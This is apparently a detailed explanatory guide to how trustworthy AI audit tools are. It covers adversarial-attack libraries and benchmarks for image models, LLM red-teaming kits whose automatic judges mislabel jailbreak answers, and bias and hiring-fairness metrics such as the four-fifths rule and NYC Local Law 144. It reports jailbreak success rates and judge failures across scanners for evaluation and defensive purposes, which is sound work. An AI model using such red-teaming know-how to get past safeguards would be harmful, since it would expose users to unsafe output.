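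RobustBench has since added a simpler warning, which appears when Square Attack gets a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all model in the earlier table would correctly trigger it (20.44% against 32.34%). The certified digit model would also trigger it (93.97% against 94.88%), although a proof shows that its final figure is almost exactly right. Neither this warning nor the six indicators can show that a model's robustness has been measured correctly. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of fault but can't show that no faults remain.

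### AttackBench: the same attack in different libraries

An auditor who chooses APGD must also choose which implementation to run. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested how much that choice matters. It used 102 attack implementations from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, AdvLib, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and from the original authors' code. The targets were five networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and four for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

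Each attack could use the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts these uses and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns correct predictions and zero gradients so that the attack can't progress further. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, even if the attack returns a worse one. Saving the best example is fair to the algorithms, but it hides the silent-success fault. A user who runs the same library without the wrapper may get weaker results than the benchmark reports.

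AttackBench doesn't score attacks at one fixed budget. It plots robust accuracy against the budget and measures the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. It then draws the same curve for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest alteration that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The optimality score is

(ρ × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ × ε₀ − area for the best attack),

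where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no image correct. An attack as good as the best scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known alterations that fool it have sizes 1 and 3. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 3 and the best attack's area is 2, the average of the two sizes. An attack that needs alterations of sizes 2 and 3 has an area of 2.5, so its score is (3 − 2.5) / (3 − 2) = 50%.

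In this score, "best" means best among the tested attacks, because the true smallest alteration is unknown except in models built to have a known one. A single very robust image can also raise every score. If the example had a third image that needed an alteration of 30 under either attack, ε₀ would be 30 and the same attack would score 98%. An auditor therefore can't use an optimality score to determine how many points a weak attack would add to measured robust accuracy.

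### Why ART's version of APGD scored 26%

The largest gap Cinà and colleagues highlight is on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ₁ distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original code.

Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger, but in AttackBench they used up the limit of 2,000 model queries. The benchmark runs APGD several times per image to find the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack works. If one start takes 200 queries, the limit allows ten budgets with one start each, but only two with five starts each. ART's version of APGD often reached the limit before trying small budgets.

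The 26% is therefore partly a result of the benchmark's rules, and the cause is a default setting, not a coding error. An auditor with one fixed budget and no limit on computing time could get a better result from five starts than from one. But the auditor needs to know about the default, especially when running time is limited.

The comparison also mixes two algorithms, because the 90.9% comes from a variant of APGD designed for the ℓ₁ distance. Averaging the paper's detailed results over the five CIFAR-10 networks gives a closer comparison with plain APGD in AdvLib and adds two other distances. The ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to pixel values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change.

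| Distance | Authors' code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 91% (special variant) | 81% | 26% |
| ℓ₂ | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| ℓ∞ | 98% | 96% | 78% |

ART scored lowest throughout, trailing AdvLib by 55 points under ℓ₁ but by less than 20 under the other two distances. If ART used five starts in every case, that setting probably doesn't explain the whole ℓ₁ gap. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the follow-up paper by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), repeats the headline comparison but credits the 90.9% to AdvLib instead of the authors' code.

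On ImageNet, the original authors' APGD code scored much lower than AdvLib's version, with 36.2% against 95.9% under ℓ₂ and 39.1% against 97% under ℓ∞. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. This may explain the gap, although the same two programs scored within a few points of each other on CIFAR-10. The paper's summary table is confusing because it lists the original code beside AdvLib's 95.9%, as if the two had performed alike. In the paper's charts for individual ImageNet networks, the original version of plain APGD never appears among the leaders, which is consistent with its lower scores.

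AdvLib, Foolbox and the attacks' original implementations supplied most of the top results in AttackBench. Rony and Ben Ayed, who co-wrote AttackBench, also wrote AdvLib, and the AttackBench team helped design several of the highest-ranked attacks. The scoring is mechanical and the code is public, so this overlap doesn't invalidate the ranking, but a repeat by an unconnected group would make it more convincing.

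### Coding errors, and one that the paper doesn't list

Cinà and colleagues describe three crashes:

- The original code for an attack called BB stops if its starting points don't all fool the model.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch of images if one has a label equal to the number of classes.
- One version of Foolbox's FMN attack fails when it tries to bring an image back within its limits.

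They also note that only AdvLib lets a user set a different budget for each image. The other libraries lack this feature, but that is not a programming error. The introduction mentions five programming errors, so at least one is unaccounted for.

Other totals don't match either. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown gives 510 on CIFAR-10 (102 implementations on five networks) and 140 on ImageNet (35 on four), which makes 650. It refers to 20 attacks but lists 22. These slips don't affect the scores, but they are a reason to check the detailed tables before relying on the text.

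The detailed tables show a failure more dangerous than a crash, which does little harm in an audit because the auditor notices it. Under ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, APGD in TorchAttacks ran each CIFAR-10 network only once per image and never calculated a gradient. Its measured success rate on an undefended network was 5.2%, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. An auditor who relied on that run would have reported a robust accuracy of about 95% for a network whose accuracy other attacks reduced to zero.

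When Cinà and colleagues processed images one at a time under ℓ∞, TorchAttacks' APGD was among the best attacks, with a score of 98.5%, so the fault seems to involve batches. The paper doesn't discuss the fault, which could lie in TorchAttacks or in how the benchmark passed batches to it. A simple check on an undefended network would expose the problem, because an attack that leaves such a network with its full accuracy hasn't run properly.

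AttackBench's scoring has a related problem. An attack that succeeds on no images should get an optimality of 0% under the published formula, but these runs scored between 56% and 71%, so the software evidently handles failed attacks differently. ART's 26% is probably not much affected, because that attack eventually succeeded on between 94% and 100% of the images.

### Trust in robustness tests since 2024

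Recent software has these problems too. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a defence that the same security conference accepted in 2024. Changing one line of Sabre's evaluation code raised the attack's success rate to 100%. Three later revisions of Sabre each contained a new bug that invalidated the results. One fix added a single function call, and another disabled a single line. As with DEEPSEC, peer review missed errors that running the code could reveal.

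The EU's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues argue that a certification may be invalid if the attack behind it was flawed. They warn against using off-the-shelf attacks without validating them, particularly in regulated settings. AttackBench helps validate attacks, but only gradient attacks on image models. Its ranking has little bearing on the hiring model, whose decision trees have no useful gradients.

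Researchers still disagree about what a reliable test requires. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature and proposes an automated testing tool, calls the question "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established method for training robust models, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also describes defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Researchers had overestimated the robustness of these defences because they used faulty gradients and tested each image only once, although the cleaning is random.

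*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to how people configure and implement the attack. Comparisons between models can also change as the budget grows, which *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies. For example, one model might classify 60% of images correctly at a budget of 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, while another classifies 55% and 40% correctly. Either developer could truthfully publish a test in which its own model does better, so an auditor should report results at several budgets.

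### What formal certification offers instead

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget changes the model's label for a given image. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound, so an auditor who has both knows the range in which the true value lies. In the first example, attacks A and B left 45 of 100 images correctly classified. If a certification method proved that 38 of those were safe, the true robust accuracy would be between 38% and 45%.

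That range can be narrow. For the certified digit model tested by Croce and Hein, certificates covered 93.32% of images, and the model classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could lower the result by at most 0.64 points.

One way to certify a model is to calculate the worst case directly. Suppose the right class leads its only rival by

0.5 + 2a − 3b,

where a and b are the changes to two pixels. If neither pixel may move by more than 0.05, the lead can fall by at most 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25. It stays positive, so the label can't change. In a real network, the software has to carry such ranges through many layers. The ranges usually become wider than necessary on the way, so the method fails to certify some images that are in fact safe. Another approach, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote, which gives a guarantee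 that holds with high probability.

Certification lowers accuracy, because developers usually have to train a model specially to make the proofs work. The certified CIFAR-10 network in AttackBench classified only 39% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for the undefended one. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

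A certificate also covers only the distance measure and budget used in the proof. A guarantee about changes of up to 8/255 per pixel doesn't apply to a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign. The program that produces the certificate can also contain bugs. If an attack fools a model on a certified image without exceeding the budget, either the certification program or the attack program must be wrong.

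## Test kits for language models that rely on an automatic judge

Unlike an image classifier, a language model returns text, and testing it means deciding whether that text is biased or harmful. Open-source test kits usually leave this decision to an automatic judge, often another language model. The failure rate a kit reports therefore depends on the judge's mistakes as well as those of the model being tested.

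### How a kit produces a failure rate

Most kits send a set of prompts to the model, use a judge to label each answer as a failure or a pass, and report the share of failures. In the security scanner described in *garak* (2024), "probes" supply the prompts and "detectors" judge the answers. Some judges apply fixed rules, such as searching for phrases typical of a refusal. Others are language models with written instructions on what counts as a failure.

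The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework of this kind. A test in Inspect combines a dataset, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that compares the answer with a target text or has a model grade it. The institute also offers a library of more than 200 ready-made tests. The library's latest release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), dates from 23 November 2026 and is still in beta.

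Singapore's equivalent is the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot, which had reached version 0.7.6 by early 2026. It combines benchmarks with red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. LangFair, a package from the US health company CVS Health, instead tests a model on the user's own prompts, because bias risks depend on what the model is for (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025). Its metrics cover toxicity, stereotypes and how answers change when a prompt mentions a different group.

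### What judge errors do to the result

Suppose the hiring company adds a chatbot for applicants, and an auditor tests it with 1,000 prompts. The chatbot answers 50 of them badly, so its true failure rate is 5%. The judge catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
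| All answers | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The kit reports a failure rate of 14%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are fine. In general,

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

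Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The 2025 paper shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge overstates failure rates below 50% and understates those above, so it would report a true rate of 80% as 74%. In image tests, by contrast, a weak attack can only make a model look safer than it is.

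### What the correction assumes

The auditor has to estimate the catch rate and false alarm rate from answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If people had labelled 100 bad and 100 good answers, the interval for the chatbot would run from 0 to about 12%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, since nearly all the chatbot's answers are good. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, people would label about six good answers for every bad one.

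The auditor could estimate the failure rate more precisely without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot and found ten failures, the interval would run from about 3% to 9%. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers, the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to have this advantage on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, but one was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The judge is therefore least useful when failures are rare, as developers hope they will be in a safety test.

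Reusing one set of labels for many models would save work, but it only works if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the false alarm rate on this chatbot were really 14%, the judge would report a 14% failure rate even if the chatbot never failed, and the correction would still return 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption when it applies the formula to a judge that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. It used 164 labelled pairs to correct the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The judge made three false alarms on 94 dissimilar pairs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate from about 1% to 9%.

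*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge flags 60% of bad answers and 50% of good ones, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

### Judges compared with human labels

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the judges in Garak, the scanner mentioned above. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, collected about 23,000 answers, and used a language model as a second judge to label the same answers. Its labels differed from Garak's on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

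Erez and colleagues used a third language model as a verifier to find out which judge was right. In the 22 categories, Garak's own judges agreed with the verifier 72% of the time, and the replacement judge agreed 89% of the time. These figures measure agreement between programs, and two language models may share errors. The human check was small, with one researcher labelling 200 answers and agreeing with the verifier on 93% of them.

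The averages hide large differences between categories:

| Category | Garak's judge | Replacement judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |

Garak's judge for misleading claims agreed only 2% of the time, so reversing its yes-or-no verdicts would have raised agreement to 98%. It was probably applying nearly the opposite definition of success. In the "topic" category, both judges did little better than chance, so the definition of success may be unclear. Garak's own judges were more accurate in four of the 22 categories, and replacing the judges in 17 categories gave a slightly better overall result than replacing them in all 22.

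A larger set of human labels suggests that language models can also be poor judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 labels for answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialised safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On plain harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's.

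These results don't show how the judges would perform on a complete test, because people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. That selection removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Of the flagged answers, people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the fifth judge was right about only 22% of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) A figure this low doesn't necessarily mean the judge was terrible. In the chatbot example, a judge with 90% accuracy was right about only 32% of the answers it flagged, because failures were rare.

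Using several judges may not help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found prompts on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge usually was too. In Erez and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of three language models scored 88.1%, slightly below what the best of the three scored alone.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could also raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. With an increase that large, the chatbot's judge would catch 66% of bad answers instead of 90%. The reported rate would be 12.8%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 3.5% instead of 5%.

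### Several kits on the same models

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four kits on the same four models. The table shows the share of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, that each kit counted as successful:

| Kit | Prompts | Command-R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
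| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

Depending on the kit, an auditor could truthfully report that jailbreaks worked on GPT-4o 8% or 55% of the time. The weakest model was Mistral Small in PyRIT's results and Command-R in those of the other three kits. Much of this variation comes from the kits' different prompts. But Brokman and colleagues also labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand and found substantial judge errors in every kit. Garak's judges were the worst, and were wrong about 37% of successful attacks. One rule-based judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even in an answer where the model offered to write unethical content.

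The paper names PyRIT's judges as the most reliable, but its error table probably prints fractions as percentages, so that 0.05% means 5%. Several entries are as low as 0.05% for sets of only 41 prompts, where a single mistake would give an error rate of 2.4%. With that correction, PyRIT's average error would be slightly higher than Giskard's. The kits have also changed since these tests in late 2024.

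A newer comparison, *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ran PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam on 46 scenarios in ten applications, three times each. It checked what the application had done, for example whether a payment had gone out, instead of relying on the kits' own judges. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each caused a violation in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0%). With partial credit, PyRIT narrowly beat Dreadnode on average, but Dreadnode won one of the three repetitions.

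Such checks can distinguish a worrying answer from an actual failure. In one run, a banking assistant chose the wrong payee but asked the user to confirm, so no money moved and the check recorded no violation. A judge that read only the assistant's reply might have reported one. These checks work only when a failure leaves a trace that a program can find, which a biased remark usually doesn't.

### One bias benchmark, several scores

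Test programs can score the same benchmark differently even when no language model acts as judge. *BBQ* (2021) introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "Can't be determined" because the context doesn't include enough information. Other versions of the questions do include it.

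According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), BBQ originally had four metrics: an accuracy and a bias score for each of the two kinds of context. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that lack the necessary information. It correctly chooses "Can't be determined" 80 times, the stereotyped person 15 times and the other person five times. Its accuracy is 80%. Among the 20 answers that name a person, the bias is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 on a scale from −100 to 100. BBQ's original bias score for these questions multiplies that 50 by the share of wrong answers, 0.2, which gives 10 for the same answers.

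Accuracy alone may not reveal the bias. If the 20 wrong answers were split evenly between the two people, accuracy would still be 80%, but both bias scores would be 0.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that studies using BBQ define its bias scores differently, so it is unclear whether a difference between two published results comes from the models or the formulas. Test conditions also vary. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* notes that the version in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, forces the model to choose an option and gives it no worked examples, and that this is "not the original evaluation".

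### Prompt wording, answer parsing and sampling

Before the judge scores an answer, the kit has to format the prompt, run the model and extract the answer from its output. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) cites research showing that scores change with the prompt's format, the order of examples and the version of the test program. It adds that programs for running models differ in how they mark the turns of a conversation, set sampling options and process the output.

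Parsing, the step that extracts the answer, can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the kit can't read 60 of those answers because they lack the expected letter, measured accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official results for 14 benchmarks with local reruns. For one benchmark, the official records contained empty outputs, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. In a safety test, empty outputs could make the model look safer than it is, because they contain nothing harmful. For another benchmark, the same recipe selected different questions in the official run and the rerun, so the results weren't comparable.

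Sampling adds further variation because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The temperature setting controls how much the answers vary, and Inspect's version of BBQ lets the user choose it. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) describes bias scores from a single run as unreliable and averages them over 50 random seeds. An example in *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), LangFair's companion paper, generates 25 answers per prompt.

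A kit that collects several answers to each prompt must also define what counts as a failure. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being bad, a kit that scores each answer separately would report a failure rate of about 5%. A kit that counts a prompt as failed when any of its 25 answers is bad would report about 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵), even with a perfect judge.

Scores from a judge that is a language model also vary between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran a 95-task test 23 times with the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the model and the judge contributed to this variation, the judge because it wrote new marking criteria for each run. An auditor who ran the test once before and once after a change to the model could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

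### Whether a consistent judge can still rank models

A judge that gets the exact rate wrong can still put models in the right order, which may be all a developer needs. If the judge has the same error rates for every model and flags bad answers more often than good ones, the formula always gives a higher expected reported rate for a higher true rate. With the chatbot's judge, true rates of 2% and 5% become 11.6% and 14%.

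However, the errors shrink the measured gap and add noise. With 1,000 prompts per model, the imperfect judge would rank these two models in the wrong order about one time in 20, while a perfect judge would almost never do so.

The order of the models can also be wrong on average when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a second chatbot has a true failure rate of 8%, but its style triggers false alarms on only 4% of good answers. Its reported rate is 0.90 × 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.92 = 10.9%, so it looks safer than the first chatbot, at 14%. The differences that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found between models make this a realistic concern. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds to it, having found, with human ratings as a reference, that GPT-4 as a judge favoured answers from models in its own family. Lee and colleagues also found cases where the judge's raw verdicts put models in a different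 order from human votes, and where their correction improved the order.

Rankings of attacks can also be wrong because the judge flags harmless answers. Some attacks collect many answers to a prompt and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this type had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

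An auditor who wants to compare models can label a random sample of each model's answers, including answers that the judge passed, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. This brings back much of the labelling work that the judge was meant to save, but it tests whether the error rates are similar across models, which the ranking depends on.

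## Which assurance claims the tools' results can support

In Singapore's AI Verify, toolkit results are only one part of the report a company produces. The other part covers 85 criteria in 11 checklists about the company's processes, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from business accounting. In the paper's terms, an audit covers what a system produces, while assurance also covers how people designed, built and deployed it. The toolkits measure only what the system produces, so a claim about a whole system always needs other evidence.

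### The World Privacy Forum's review

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, reviews 18 "AI governance tools", mostly from governments and international bodies. The term covers guidance documents, questionnaires and procurement forms as well as software. The report found that seven of the 18 (39%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that Kaye and Dixon judged unsuitable: SHAP, LIME and fairness measures that use the US four-fifths rule, the source of the 80% threshold in Aequitas.

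Six of the seven mention SHAP, LIME or Shapley values. They are Chile's bidding terms for public AI projects, a data science handbook from the Inter-American Development Bank, an Indian policy paper, AI Verify, a method Singapore's Veritas project developed for financial firms, and the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The seventh, a framework from the US Government Accountability Office, mentions only AIF360.

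Kaye and Dixon counted a tool even if it only mentioned a method with known problems. They count the American framework, which names AIF360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. They object to AIF360 because the documentation for one of its mitigation routines cites a 2015 paper that uses the 80% threshold. They also count Veritas, although one of its documents warns that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias". The 39% is therefore the share of tools that point readers towards a method with known problems, and some of those readers may use the method well.

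The main objection to SHAP and LIME, which Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, is that they usually explain one prediction and can mislead people about a complex model as a whole. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns in a reply included in the article, but said that the OECD couldn't vet every tool in its catalogue and didn't endorse any of them. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems.

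The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* carries a disclaimer that its contents are "not vetted or endorsed". An auditor therefore cannot use a listing there as evidence of a tool's quality.

Singapore has since combined two of the seven tools, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify and Beyond* describes. AI Verify still offers SHAP. Its main fairness test lists eight error-rate comparisons but no ratio of selection rates, so it doesn't apply the four-fifths rule. The eight comparisons form four pairs, each using two rates that always add up to 100%, such as a group's true positive rate and false negative rate.

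Even these four can give conflicting results. The hiring model's TPR gap is 20 points, but 80% of the women it shortlists are qualified (24 of 30), as are 80% of the men (40 of 50). A company could report only the second comparison from the same test and show no gap.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies have used since 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the employer must then conduct a formal study to show that the selection procedure is relevant to the job. A ratio below 0.8 therefore leads to an inquiry but doesn't determine its outcome.

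A ratio above 0.8 isn't conclusive either. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Kaye and Dixon recount that in 2023 the EEOC's chair found it "worrisome" when employers or vendors suggested that meeting the threshold was enough.

An employer that selects 98% of men and 80% of women passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.82, although women are ten times as likely to be rejected. The rule also ignores sample size. Selecting three of ten women and five of ten men gives a ratio of 0.60, which fails, although the gap could easily be due to chance. Selecting 4,100 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men gives 0.82, which passes, even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

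Putting the 0.8 threshold into a fairness library lets people apply it to loans or medical care in countries where the American guidelines have no force. Kaye and Dixon compare such use to prescribing a drug "off-label", for a condition regulators haven't approved it to treat. Their criticism applies more to the threshold than to the ratio. A Singaporean bank can learn from comparing approval rates, but it needs its own reason for treating 0.79 as a failure and 0.81 as a pass.

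The threshold is also losing its official support in the United States. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

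According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's reasoning, arguing that many Supreme Court decisions have treated Title VII's rules on unequal outcomes as enforceable. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) adds that employers' liability for such outcomes would outlast the guidelines. American employers thus still have a reason to measure selection rates, but a library that cites federal guidance to justify its 0.8 threshold may soon need another justification.

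### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 has its own definition of the ratio. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the required calculation:

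impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

For the hiring model, men's impact ratio is 1 and women's is 0.60. The law requires the employer to publish the 0.60 but sets no minimum ratio.

By this definition a ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained at least one ratio above 1. They attribute this mostly to different views about which groups could serve as the comparison. The fairness library AIF360 can cause the same problem, because its ratio exceeds 1 whenever the group that the user calls privileged does worse. Fairlearn's ratio never exceeds 1, but the library gives only the smallest of the ratios that the law requires.

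For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at the auditing company Holistic AI, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, so both impact ratios are 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 18 of them are men, it selects 2% of the women and 18% of the men, and the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

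*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, which leaves that choice to the auditor.

### What the published audits contain

Employers have published few audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found 13 reports, and Gerchick and colleagues later found 44, which contained 116 audits. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters have the final say.

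Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 reports, 96% were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for each of the 13 reports to contain one.

Missing data makes the ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change each result. Suppose another 40 people applied to the hiring company without stating their sex. If all 40 were women and the model rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 30 / 140 = 21%. If it shortlisted them all, the rate would be 70 / 140 = 50%. With men's rate still at 50%, women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.

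Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when the researchers assumed that people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else. The 28% figure is more realistic, although people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from people who state it.

The law allows test data when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of being above the median, so if the groups are large, the impact ratios will usually be near 1 however biased the tool is. These ratios are not evidence about the tool, even if a library computes them correctly.

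In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found only one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but city operators misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools.

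The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities.

### Laws that don't name a method

Local Law 144 is unusual in prescribing a formula. The EU's AI Act classes AI used for employment as high-risk, so it is relevant to systems like the hiring model. But Agarwal and Nene (2025) observe in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that laws of this kind may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools.

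Technical standards supply some of the missing detail. Agarwal and Nene list ISO/IEC TS 4213 for measuring how well a model classifies, ISO/IEC 24029-2 for the robustness of neural networks, and an Indian standard for rating fairness that includes a certification process. A standard can specify which procedure to follow, but an auditor who follows it with a faulty library would still get a wrong result. Evidence about the library has to come from testing it or from tool qualification, a documented process showing that a software tool is fit for a stated use.

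### From a selection rate to "does not discriminate"

Suppose the hiring company retrains its model, and the new version shortlists 410 of 1,000 women and 420 of 1,000 men. The company could make any of the claims below. Each claim needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "In this sample, the model shortlisted 41% of women and 42% of men." | Correct code, the library's version and settings, and the number of applicants whose sex is unknown |
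| "Among all our applicants, men's selection rate is at most about 5 points above women's." | A representative sample and a confidence interval (here −3 to 5 points) |
| "The model recognises qualified women and qualified men about equally well." | TPR and FPR for each group, and proof that "qualified" reflects ability and not recruiters' preferences |
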